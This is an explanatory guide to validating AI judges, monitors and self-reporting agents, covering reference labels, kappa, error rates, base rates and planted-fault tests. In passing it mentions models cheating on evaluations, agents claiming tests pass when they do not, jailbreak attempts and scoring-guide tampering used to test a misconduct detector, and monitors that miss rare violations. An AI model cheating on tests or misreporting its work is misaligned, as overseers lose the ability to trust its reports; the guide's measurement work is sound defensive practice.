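# How to validate AI systems that report on or evaluate other AI systems

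## What an AI judge or reporter does, and what it means to trust one

An AI judge is an AI model that scores, ranks or flags the work of another system, usually another AI model. An AI reporter is an AI model that people rely on to describe what happened, including its own actions. Validating either one means gathering evidence of how often it is wrong and in what way, and determining whether those errors are acceptable for its intended use.

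AI judges and reporters are needed because AI agents produce more material than people can read. An AI agent is a system in which a language model works on a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It leaves a transcript of its instructions, reasoning, commands and results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that one run can involve thousands of actions and millions of tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. After OpenAI described its internal monitoring in March 2026, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that a model had read tens of millions of agent runs in five months and passed about 1,000 moderate alerts on to people. No human staff could have read that many runs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a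 guide by people at the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and other evaluators, calls it impractical to read every transcript in a large dataset. It recommends that people read a sample themselves and use software, including language models, to search the rest.

Anyone who reads only the model's output inherits its errors, and so does everyone who relies on that reader. Kirgis and colleagues point out that scores on benchmarks, the field's standard test sets, shape decisions about which models to release, fund and deploy. If the model that grades a benchmark passes wrong answers, the developer and the customer see the same inflated score, and quite possibly neither has looked at any of the answers.

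### Verdicts and accounts

A judge gives a verdict on someone else's work. It may score one item, choose between two or rank several, and it may also return an explanation or suggestions for improvement (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, 2025). People use these verdicts to measure how good a model is, to label data and to train other models. In training, the judge's scores steer the model, so the judge's flaws can end up in that model's behaviour.

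Judges go by several names. Those that grade answers are often called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) or "autograder". A "scanner" searches transcripts for some pattern, though Dubois and colleagues also use the word for a plain keyword search without AI. A "monitor" watches agents for misconduct. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how the leading AI companies monitor the agents they use internally. A separate model reviews transcripts afterward and flags suspicious activity, then human reviewers examine the flagged cases and decide what to do. Judges can also check other tests. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how CAISI used AI tools of this kind to find and fix cases in which models had cheated on its own evaluations.

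A reporter tells people what happened. A familiar example is a coding agent that works for an hour and then writes that it has fixed the bug and that all the tests pass. Its user often reads only that message. Other reporters describe a different system's work. *Transect* (2026), for example, presents software that turns a long transcript into a navigable account of what the agent did, with each part linked to the transcript turns it is based on.

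Judges and reporters fail in different ways. A judge usually picks its verdict from a short list of possible answers, so anyone who has the right answers can count its mistakes. A report contains many statements. A reader can check some of them against log files, but nobody can check others, and the report may mislead by omission even when every statement in it is true. When an agent reports on its own work, whatever spoiled the work can also spoil the report. For example, an agent that misunderstood the task is likely to report that it has completed the task.

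One piece of software may both judge and report. The pipeline in *Transect* can call language models to classify or rate the agent's behaviour, and it includes their verdicts in the finished account, so any wrong verdict reaches the reader too.

### Reference labels, reliability and validity

To tell whether a judge or reporter is wrong, people need some idea of the right verdict. They compare its verdicts with reference labels, which usually come from human experts. For instance, two security engineers might read 300 transcripts and mark each one "violation" or "no violation".

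Some questions are harder to label than others. A short program or one careful person can establish whether an agent's command succeeded. Whether a reply is harmful is a matter of opinion in borderline cases, and for those Dubois and colleagues call for several raters, who will often disagree. Ideally, none of the raters sees the judge's output or knows what result the researcher hopes for. Even then, the labels are only evidence of the right answer. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt much of the human judgement that researchers have used to check AI judges, because the people who collected it often gave raters vague instructions or left the criteria undefined. The standard statistic for measuring how far raters and judges agree is kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

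The rest of the basic vocabulary comes from educational and psychological testing, which has had shared standards since 1966. Three American professional bodies publish them together, and the current edition is *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014).

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999) gives the example of a student who takes a test twice and gets very similar scores. An AI judge is reliable in this sense if it returns the same verdicts each time it evaluates the same transcripts.

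Validity means measuring what one intends to measure. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon, whose company No More Marking uses AI judges to assess pupils' writing, imagine an AI marker that responds only to the length of an essay. This would be an extreme case of invalidity, because the marks would be highly reproducible but meaningless as a measure of writing quality.

Chehbouni and colleagues treat random errors, which make results inconsistent when the procedure is repeated, as a problem of reliability, and systematic errors, which skew results the same way each time, as a problem of validity. Reliability is easy to check because a team can run the judge twice and compare the results, without human labels. Rerunning the judge does not expose systematic errors, however, so a team that checks only reliability will tend to overrate its judge.

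*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes two conditions for validity. An edit that leaves the relevant quality unchanged should not change the verdict, and a small edit that changes that quality should. For a judge that looks for unauthorised deletions, rewriting the agent's chatty commentary in a formal tone should not change the verdict, but altering one command so that the agent deletes a protected file instead of reading it should. The second condition is necessary because a judge that never changes its verdict would meet the first and still be useless.

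Writers on AI do not use these words consistently. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, follows an engineering standard in defining reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the accuracy of a judge's verdicts as one component of its reliability. So a claim that a judge is "reliable" might mean that its verdicts are consistent, that it does not break down, or that its verdicts are correct. The older testing sense, consistency, is the narrowest of these, and it usefully keeps consistency separate from correctness. "Trustworthy" is adequate for the everyday idea that one can depend on a source.

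### Counting a judge's errors

A judge that sorts cases into two groups can go wrong in two directions, and one number cannot describe both. With a judge that screens for violations, the standard figures are these:

- Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge identifies. If 10 transcripts contain violations and the judge flags 9 of them, its sensitivity is 0.90.
- Specificity is the share of innocent cases that the judge clears. If 100 transcripts are innocent and the judge clears 95, its specificity is 0.95.
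- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations. If the judge flags 4 transcripts and only 1 contains a violation, its precision is 0.25.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent transcripts through a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and 200 of the transcripts contain violations. The judge catches 0.90 × 200 = 180 of the violations and misses 20. Of the 9,800 transcripts without violations, it clears 0.95 × 9,800 = 9,310 and wrongly flags 490.

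| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violation | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No violation | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The precision is 180 ÷ 670, or about 0.27. Nearly three in four flags are false alarms, even though the judge's two error rates looked respectable. This happens because innocent transcripts outnumber violations by 49 to 1, so the 5% of innocent transcripts wrongly flagged far outnumber the 90% of violations caught.

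Doctors meet the same effect when they screen for rare diseases. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that as a disease becomes rarer, sensitivity and specificity stay broadly stable, while the positive predictive value (the medical term for precision) falls. With 2,000 violations among the 10,000 transcripts, the judge in the example would catch 1,800 and raise 400 false alarms, for a precision of 0.82. With only 20 violations, it would catch 18 and raise 499 false alarms, and its precision would drop below 0.04. A judge's precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common violations were in the transcripts used to measure it.

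Overall accuracy is an even worse summary. The judge in the table gets 9,490 of 10,000 verdicts right, or 94.9%, but a program that cleared every transcript without reading it would get 98% right and catch no violations. The raw count of flags also overstates the violation rate, since the judge flags 670 transcripts, or 6.7%, when only 2% contain violations.

People are also much more likely to notice false alarms than missed violations. The 490 false alarms go to human reviewers, who can throw them out, but the 20 missed violations are among the 9,330 cleared transcripts, which nobody has a reason to open. A company that reads only the flagged transcripts can calculate its judge's precision but not its sensitivity. To estimate sensitivity, somebody also has to read a sample of the cleared transcripts, as Dubois and colleagues advise for any scanner that reports only what it detects.

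Real companies do not have the table, because if they knew which 200 transcripts contained violations, they would not need the judge. They have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a labelled sample, a set of cases that have both a judge's verdict and a reference label. They also have to say what they count as a "positive". For a screener it is a violation. For a judge that marks answers it is usually a correct answer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) follows this convention and gives the example of a judge that rejects 10% of the correct answers and accepts 30% of the incorrect ones, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity 0.7. A reader who thought "positive" meant an incorrect answer would mistake this lenient judge for a harsh one.

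### How trust comes into dispute

A judge or reporter may run for months before anyone questions it. Those questions tend to start in one of three ways.

One of the cases that Kirgis and colleagues collect is a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks for testing AI agents, which led to a 16% underestimate for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When an error like this is found, every earlier result scored the same way may also be wrong.

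The source may also change. A supplier may replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, or an engineer may reword the judge's instructions. Even if nothing has gone wrong, the old error rates describe a judge that is no longer in use.

People affected by an AI judge's verdicts may refuse to accept them, as Texas school districts did with the automated scoring of pupils' written test answers. Such a dispute can begin before anyone has proved an error, and it is the hardest kind to answer with averages, because the owner of a flagged transcript can infer very little from a specificity of 0.95 about whether that flag was right.

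All three depend on what the original validation established, which is often less than people assumed. The National Research Council insists that testers validate particular inferences from a score and particular uses of it, not the test in general, and that each new purpose needs its own validation. NIST likewise ties validation to "a specific intended use or application", a phrase from an international quality standard. Validating an AI judge therefore supports a claim about one version of the judge, one task and one kind of material.

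A judge's version includes its instructions and scoring guide as well as the model. Different models may respond differently to the same instructions, so Dubois and colleagues want the whole setup validated again whenever the model changes. Validation on one task may not carry over to another, because a judge that is good at spotting deleted files may be poor at rating how serious the deletion was. The material matters too. Error rates from coding transcripts are at best a guess about error rates on customer-service conversations, where a violation looks quite different.

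How good a judge needs to be depends on what it is used for. If the company in the example uses its judge to choose what human reviewers read, they read 670 transcripts instead of 10,000, and those 670 contain nine-tenths of the violations. Many reviewers would gladly accept that. If the company instead shuts down every agent whose transcript the judge flags, 490 of the 670 shutdowns will be mistakes.

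## Measuring agreement with human judgement

The error rates a team calculates from a labelled sample are only as reliable as the labels. Even with excellent labels, the most common summary, the percentage of cases on which the judge and the human agree, can be very high for a useless judge.

### How people make reference labels

Labellers need to know the subject. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda et al., 2026) compared how AI judges and doctors scored answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. The researchers recruited six bilingual general practitioners, each with at least three years of clinical experience, and split them into two groups of three. In each group, two doctors separately scored every answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus and likelihood of harm. They then met, with the third doctor presiding, to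 discuss every score on which they differed by more than one point. The researchers removed the 18 cases that the doctors could not settle.

This procedure is sensible but has drawbacks. The removed cases were presumably among the hardest, so the judge's errors on them are not counted. The researchers also kept no record of how scores changed in discussion, so we can't tell how much the doctors disagreed at first. The alternative is to have many people rate each answer and keep the full distribution of ratings. That is expensive and, as Williams and colleagues point out, still does not establish which raters are right.

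Labellers sometimes disagree because they interpret the scoring guide differently, and practice helps. In the protocol for another Rwandan study, *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, doctors work through 10 simulated cases together before they review real consultations independently in panels of three.

Other disagreement is worth investigating. Writing in the Hindustan Times in October 2026, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam complains that teams average the scores or take a majority vote instead. If a reviewer missed a date, the team should correct the label. If the scoring guide omits deadlines, someone has to add them and recheck earlier batches. If reviewers split over whether a customer service bot should offer an immediate refund, the organisation has to settle its policy. Tallam also cites an analysis of 284 papers on evaluating long texts. More than half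 did not report how well their human reviewers agreed, and fewer than a third explained how they resolved disagreements.

Labellers should also reach their verdicts before they see the judge's, even though approving a machine's draft looks quicker than starting from nothing. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of showing people a machine's suggestions, using 410 paid crowdworkers. The main task was to tag 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and COVID vaccines, using a list of 20 themes. Some workers saw only the excerpt, while others also saw tags suggested by GPT-4. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it.

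When the workers labelled without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, their majority vote agreed with 40% of its tags. When they saw the suggestions, it agreed with 81% to 87%, depending on the display, and one of those displays openly said that the tags came from AI. GPT-4's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels it had influenced. The suggestions made the workers more confident but did not save them time.

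Using several labellers does not solve this problem. All five workers backed 8% of GPT-4's tags when they worked unaided, but 38% when the interface highlighted the tags in advance, so the contaminated labels also looked more trustworthy by the usual test of human agreement. These were crowdworkers on a subjective task, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would be less influenced. Hiding the judge's verdict takes so little effort that it makes sense to do it with experts too.

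### Kappa

Two raters who both say "no violation" nearly all the time will agree nearly all the time, even if neither of them reads anything. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, removes the agreement that would arise this way:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater flagged cases at random but at their own overall rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

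In the example, the judge and the reference labels agree on 180 violations and 9,310 innocent transcripts, so pₒ = 9,490 ÷ 10,000 = 0.949. The judge flags 6.7% of transcripts, and 2% are labelled as violations. By chance, both would flag 0.067 × 0.02 = 0.0013 of the transcripts, and both would clear 0.933 × 0.98 = 0.9143. These sum to pₑ = 0.9157. Kappa is therefore (0.9490 − 0.9157) ÷ (1 − 0.9157), or about 0.40. The program that never flags anything agrees with the labels 98% of the time, but its chance agreement is also 98%, so its kappa is 0.

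Kappa depends heavily on how common violations are. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, kappa is 0.82 if 2,000 of the 10,000 transcripts contain violations, but 0.06 if only 20 do. A team whose labelled sample has many more violations than ordinary traffic will therefore get a much higher kappa than it would on that traffic. Kappa also treats a missed violation and a false alarm as equally bad. It is safer to publish the whole table of verdicts against labels, from which a reader can calculate kappa, sensitivity and specificity and, with more work, correct the violation rate that the judge reports.

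For scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With the common quadratic weights, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Raw agreement is still often reported as the main figure. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) presents a test of AI assistants for doctors and validates its judge on 3,864 scoring items, of which trained annotators and the judge agreed on 95.37%. How good that is depends on how many items pass. If every item were a simple pass or fail, and the annotators and the judge each passed half of them, 95.37% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.91. If each passed 95% of them, it would mean a kappa of 0.51.

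Whichever statistic is used, the judge's agreement with humans needs to be compared with how well humans agree with each other. *Healthier LLMs* (2026) had two people and an AI judge review 100 answers to public health questions. Overall, the judge agreed with one reviewer about as well as the two reviewers agreed with each other, at a kappa of roughly 0.55. Factual consistency was the hardest quality to assess for both the humans and the judge, so the researchers left it out of their later analysis. Leaving it out was honest, but it meant the later analysis didn't cover a quality that matters in public health.

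A judge can also have a good overall kappa but never use one of the categories. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether AI models give in to pressure from simulated emergency patients. On the main question of whether the models gave in, a panel of three AI judges matched two clinicians almost perfectly over 95 conversations, with kappas of 0.957 and 0.936. One clinician also labelled 5.3% of the conversations as "avoidance" and the other labelled 10.5%, but the panel never used that label.

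### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The largest comparison of judges so far comes from Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026 they ran 21 models from nine providers as judges, in 118 runs that produced about 541,000 judgments. In each case the judge read two answers to the same question and chose the better one. The researchers used three benchmarks:

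- MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with human experts' preferences, and the experts could call a tie.
- JudgeBench has 350 items in mathematics, coding and other fields, with labels for objective correctness.
- RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer.

On MT-Bench, raw agreement with the experts ranged from 0.788 to 0.851, while kappa ranged from 0.376 to 0.511. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points across the judges. The mean gap was 38.6 points on MT-Bench, 23.7 on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation" and conclude that raw agreement badly overstates how well judges discriminate.

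The conclusion is right, but much of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench is probably not due to chance correction. The raw figure excludes every comparison that the experts called a tie. The kappa figure seems to include them, because the paper puts its chance baseline at about one-third, which is what three equally common answers (first, second, tie) would give. If so, the two figures describe different sets of comparisons. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. If both figures covered the same comparisons, raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.77 with a baseline of one-third, or 0.70 with one-half. Chance correction would therefore explain only about 8 to 15 of the 34 points, and most of the rest would come from ties that the judge failed to match. RewardBench has no ties, and the same judge's figures there are 0.956 and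 0.898, only 6 points apart.

The paper is also wrong to attribute the large gap on MT-Bench to balanced labels raising chance agreement, because balanced labels lower it. Two equally common labels give chance agreement of 0.50, whereas the lopsided labels in the worked example give 0.92.

None of this affects the changes in rank between benchmarks, because the rankings all use kappa. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by four or more places. Llama 3.3 70B moved the most, dropping from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places and its text gives 15, but 15 is correct because only one judge had a lower kappa than Llama on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top three on every benchmark (the paper also credits Claude Opus 4.6, but its own ranking puts that model fourth on RewardBench).

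| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Test-retest, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.825 | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.988 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.810 | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.992 | 0.192 |

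Some of this movement is noise. The 21 judges' kappas are close together on MT-Bench, with an average gap of 0.6 points between neighbours, so a tiny difference can shift a judge several places. But noise does not explain the second and third rows of the table. Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B score about the same on MT-Bench, where the labels record what people prefer. On JudgeBench, where one answer is correct and the other is wrong, Opus is excellent and Llama is not far above chance.

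### Repeatable and still wrong

Test-retest reliability measures how often a judge repeats its verdicts on the same items, and a high score is easy to get. Norman and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. According to earlier work they summarise, judges repeat more than 95% of their verdicts at that setting but as few as 70% at a temperature of 1.

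Position bias is a tendency to pick an answer because of where it appears. To measure it, the researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders. A judge that ignores order will pick each position half the time, so they defined the bias as the distance from one-half. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study, with a test-retest figure of 0.992, but it also had the worst position bias, 0.192, which means it picked one position about 69% of the time. Swapping the order changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs.

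Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a similar pattern with scores instead of choices. Two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave the same score all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers, respectively, but their correlations with the average of nine human raters, who had not seen the models' scores, were only 0.275 and 0.340. The human raters correlated with one another at 0.967, an unusually high figure, so noisy human labels probably don't explain the low correlations. Both models are old and small, and newer ones would surely do better, but the results still show that a judge can give highly repeatable scores that agree poorly with human ratings.

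Norman and colleagues turn their findings into a minimum protocol for anyone about to deploy a judge:

- Report kappa, or the related statistic Krippendorff's alpha, beside raw agreement and treat it as the headline figure.
- Show each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
- Repeat the evaluation at least three times at temperature zero, with caching switched off so that the system cannot simply return a stored answer.
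- Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one based on correctness.
- If test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

This protocol is a decent minimum for a judge that compares pairs of answers. It fits a screener less well, because a screener reads one transcript at a time and has no pair to swap. The protocol also relies on public benchmarks, so a judge could pass every step without anyone testing it on the buyer's own material, let alone on planted faults.

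The evidence on verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers whatever their quality, is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the judges' verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers (below 0.011 for every judge). They warn that this result applies to one set of instructions and one way of measuring length. The Rwandan study, in which each judge scored single answers on a scale, supports this warning. For each standard increase in length, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 3.38 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.57 for Claude 4.1 Opus, compared with 1.20 for the doctors, whom GPT-5 matched. All the judges had explicit instructions to ignore length.

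### Separating consistency from alignment

A single agreement figure doesn't show whether a judge is erratic or consistently applies a different standard from the human raters. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a method from educational testing. Item response theory treats an exam result as depending on the student's ability, which nobody can observe directly, and on the properties of the questions. The paper substitutes the quality of the judged text for ability, and the wording of the judge's instructions for the questions.

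They give the judge its original instructions and three trivially altered versions: one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. The model then estimates the probability that the judge awards at least score k:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

A text's quality, θ, is the same under every wording of the instructions. Each wording has its own α, which is how sharply the scores separate good texts from bad ones, and its own thresholds βₖ, which are how good a text must be to earn each score. If a typo in the instructions changes the scores, the change therefore shows up in α and the thresholds.

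The first phase needs no human labels. It tests whether the scores distinguish between texts equally well under all four prompt wordings (the variation should be below 10%), and whether at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality reflects real differences rather than uncertainty in the estimates. On the factual consistency of news summaries, GPT-4o mini failed the first test because it was sensitive to the prompt. It varied by 92% between wordings, although its estimates were otherwise precise. Gemini 2.5 varied by only 7% on the same criterion but failed the second test, since just 55% of its variation in estimated quality reflected real differences, which rewording the prompt will not fix.

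Only judges that pass the first phase go on to the second, which compares them with humans. One measure checks whether the judge spreads texts over as wide a range of quality as people do, and another measures the distance between the distributions of the judge's scores and the human scores. A judge with the right spread but a large distance is consistently harsher or more lenient than people. Both measures compare whole distributions rather than scores for individual texts, so a judge could do well on both while ranking the texts in the wrong order. The method can therefore supplement kappa or a correlation but not replace them.

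### Why agreement falls when systems are close

Researchers validate many AI judges by having them score a few dozen AI models, ranking the models by score, and comparing that ranking with one based on human votes. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that a high correlation between the rankings can hide disagreement over individual items, and recommends also checking agreement label by label.

Rankings raise another problem because an automatic evaluation can match a human ranking well overall but much less well among systems with similar scores. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) compared the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a popular automatic evaluation, with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous answers from two models. It used Kendall's tau, which (leaving ties aside) is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same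 order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Overall, tau was 0.869, which means the two rankings agreed on the order of about 93% of pairs. Among pairs less than 2 points apart on AlpacaEval, tau was 0.196, or about 60% agreement, where chance would give 50%. Recent papers that use this evaluation typically report improvements of about 2 points.

The high overall figure comes from easy pairs. Almost any judge can tell a strong model from a weak one, and a set of very different models contains many such pairs. Developers rarely need to compare models that far apart. They want to know whether a new version of a model beats last week's, and the two may give answers so alike that there is barely a difference to detect.

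Xu and colleagues identify another cause in evaluations that compare every system with one fixed reference model. If the reference is far stronger than both systems, both lose nearly every comparison and score near zero, whichever is better. Human votes are also less decisive for close pairs, so some of the fall in agreement probably reflects noise in those votes as well as errors by the judge. Either way, a 2-point gain on such an evaluation is weak evidence of progress. Xu and colleagues propose validating a judge on pairs of systems as close in quality as the ones it will need to rank.

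### Doctors in Rwanda and essay markers in Britain

Williams and colleagues had five AI judges score the same answers as the Rwandan doctors. By weighted kappa, the doctors agreed with one another at 0.32 on average, the judges with the doctors at 0.22, and the judges with one another at 0.53. The same judge run twice agreed with itself at 0.90. A team that looked only at the last two figures would have overestimated how well the judges matched the doctors.

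The doctors' kappa of 0.32 looks strangely low, given that they had already discussed their scores until they were within one point of each other. Kappa can be that low when most scores fall at the same end of the scale, because the agreement expected by chance is then high. Krippendorff's alpha, computed across each whole group, was 0.55 for the doctors and 0.50 for the judges, which reverses the order given by kappa. These figures are not good grounds for concluding that either group is more consistent.

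The results for individual criteria were more informative. The researchers counted a judge as equivalent to the doctors if its expected score was very likely to fall within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, met this standard on 4 of the 11 criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on 8 and GPT-5 was too harsh on 8. None of the judges detected demographic bias in any of roughly 3,000 responses, although the doctors found some. By contrast, OpenAI's HealthBench team reported that GPT-4.1 matched doctors on all 34 HealthBench criteria. HealthBench asks the judge yes-or-no questions written for each case, such as whether the answer gives the right dosage, and Williams and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the difference.

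The doctors had biases too. Their odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times greater when a human had written the answer. The human answers may have been better, but either way, an AI judge that did not share this preference would agree with the doctors less. The reason to use AI judges despite these problems is cost. A doctor's evaluation cost $9.17 per response, and even the most expensive AI judge was 75 times cheaper.

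Agreement with human markers varied widely between three British universities. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments that university staff had already marked for students' degrees. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose prompts and tested the models on the other 608. The best weighted kappa from any model or combination of models was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. Test-retest reliability was between 0.968 and 0.999.

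All three models gave marks closer to the middle of the range than staff did. When staff marked two assignments 10 points apart, the models' marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3 points. The models' combined marks were on average 11.6 points too high for work that staff had marked below 50, and 11.9 points too low for first-class work. The combined marks were nearly right in the low 60s, which makes the average look better, but degree results often depend on the marks at the extremes.

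Better instructions did not fix this. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts per model. Supplying the university's full marking criteria improved none of the models and made Gemini clearly worse. An explicit warning against bunching marks in the middle did not help any of them either, and the best prompt for one model did not suit another.

They also tried rescaling the marks afterwards. Adding 3.9 points to all of Claude's marks raised its kappa from 0.393 to 0.459 and cut its average error from 7.39 points to 6.71. Also stretching the marks to match the spread of human marks raised kappa further, to 0.491. But it increased the average error to 7.58 points, higher than with no correction, because stretching magnifies every mistake.

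The mix of grades at a new university may not be enough to predict a judge's performance there. Differences in that mix explained only about an eighth of the gap in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. Within the same grade bands, the same models with the same prompts were less accurate on Manchester Metropolitan's assignments. Corsi and colleagues conclude that a university has to validate a judge on its own students' work, and again when the model changes.

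The marking data cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from model error, because each assignment has a single agreed mark and no second human mark to compare it with. In older studies of university marking, correlations between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The best single model's rank correlation with staff at Cambridge, 0.67, is within that range, while the best figures at Nottingham (0.46) and Manchester Metropolitan (0.43) are just below it. Having a second person mark even 100 of the assignments blind would have given a much firmer standard for judging the models.

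## Testing with planted faults and rare violations

Estimating a judge's sensitivity requires real violations, and an ordinary sample of transcripts contains few of them. At the 2% rate in the worked example, finding 50 violations means labeling about 2,500 transcripts. If the judge catches 45 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) runs from 0.78 to 0.97. A team that can label only 500 transcripts will find about 10 violations, and if the judge catches 9, the interval starts at 0.55. At a 0.2% rate, finding 50 violations takes about 25,000 labels.

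Published test sets can also contain too few violations to show whether a detector catches them. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests Jev, a detector of AI misconduct, on 100 attempts to talk a model into breaking its rules, only one of which succeeded. In another set, a small model had 50 chances to tamper with a scoring guide and never did. Jev raised no false alarms on those 50 cases, but they can't show whether it would catch tampering.

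Testers therefore plant known violations in test material and count how many the judge finds. Planting 50 violations takes 50 edits and a careful check of each, instead of 2,500 labels.

### Why precision depends on the base rate

Planting faults makes violations far more common in the test than in real use, so a team cannot read precision directly off the result. It has to calculate precision from the judge's sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate p, which is the share of real transcripts that contain violations:

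precision = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The judge in the worked example (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95) therefore looks far better on a test set in which half the cases are faulty than it does in real use. Per 10,000 transcripts:

| Share with violations | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% (a planted-fault test) | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
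| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 0.2% | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise that a judge has 95% precision on a test set in which half the cases are violations. In a company where violations are rare, 27 out of 28 of the same judge's flags could be wrong.

For half of this judge's flags to be right at a base rate of 0.2%, it could raise only 18 false alarms on 9,980 clean transcripts, which means a specificity of 99.8%. Confirming a specificity that high takes many clean transcripts. If a judge raises no false alarms on 300 of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%, and at that rate only 15% of its flags would be real. When violations are rare, almost all ordinary traffic is clean, so clean transcripts are easy to collect, and people mainly need to read the ones that the judge flags.

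### How to plant a fault

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) carried out the whole procedure on AI agents that look up test results and order drugs in a simulated hospital records system. The LLM judges read the record of an agent's run and decided whether it contained an error.

To get clean runs to start from, Ghafouri had two agents attempt 315 tasks twice each and kept only the runs that passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker. Ghafouri filled the gaps with scripted runs, especially for drug orders, where agents rarely produced a usable run. This left 193 clean runs. The filtering mattered because a judge that correctly flagged an unnoticed error in a supposedly clean run would have been penalized.

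The tester then chooses faults that matter for the judge's intended use. Ghafouri used eight types, including acting on the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or too low, a skipped laboratory check and a false claim to have placed an order. Variety is important because judges find some types much more easily than others. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), the judges found most of the false statements planted in radiology reports but undercounted missing findings whenever a report had more than one. Testing them only on false statements would therefore have overstated their accuracy.

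Each faulty copy contains one fault, and the tester adjusts the rest of the transcript to fit. For instance, if the fault is a dangerous dose and the agent's final answer mentions the dose, the tester changes it there too. Otherwise the judge may catch the mismatch instead of the dangerous dose. When a fault altered a request for data, Ghafouri reran the request so that the transcript showed a real response.

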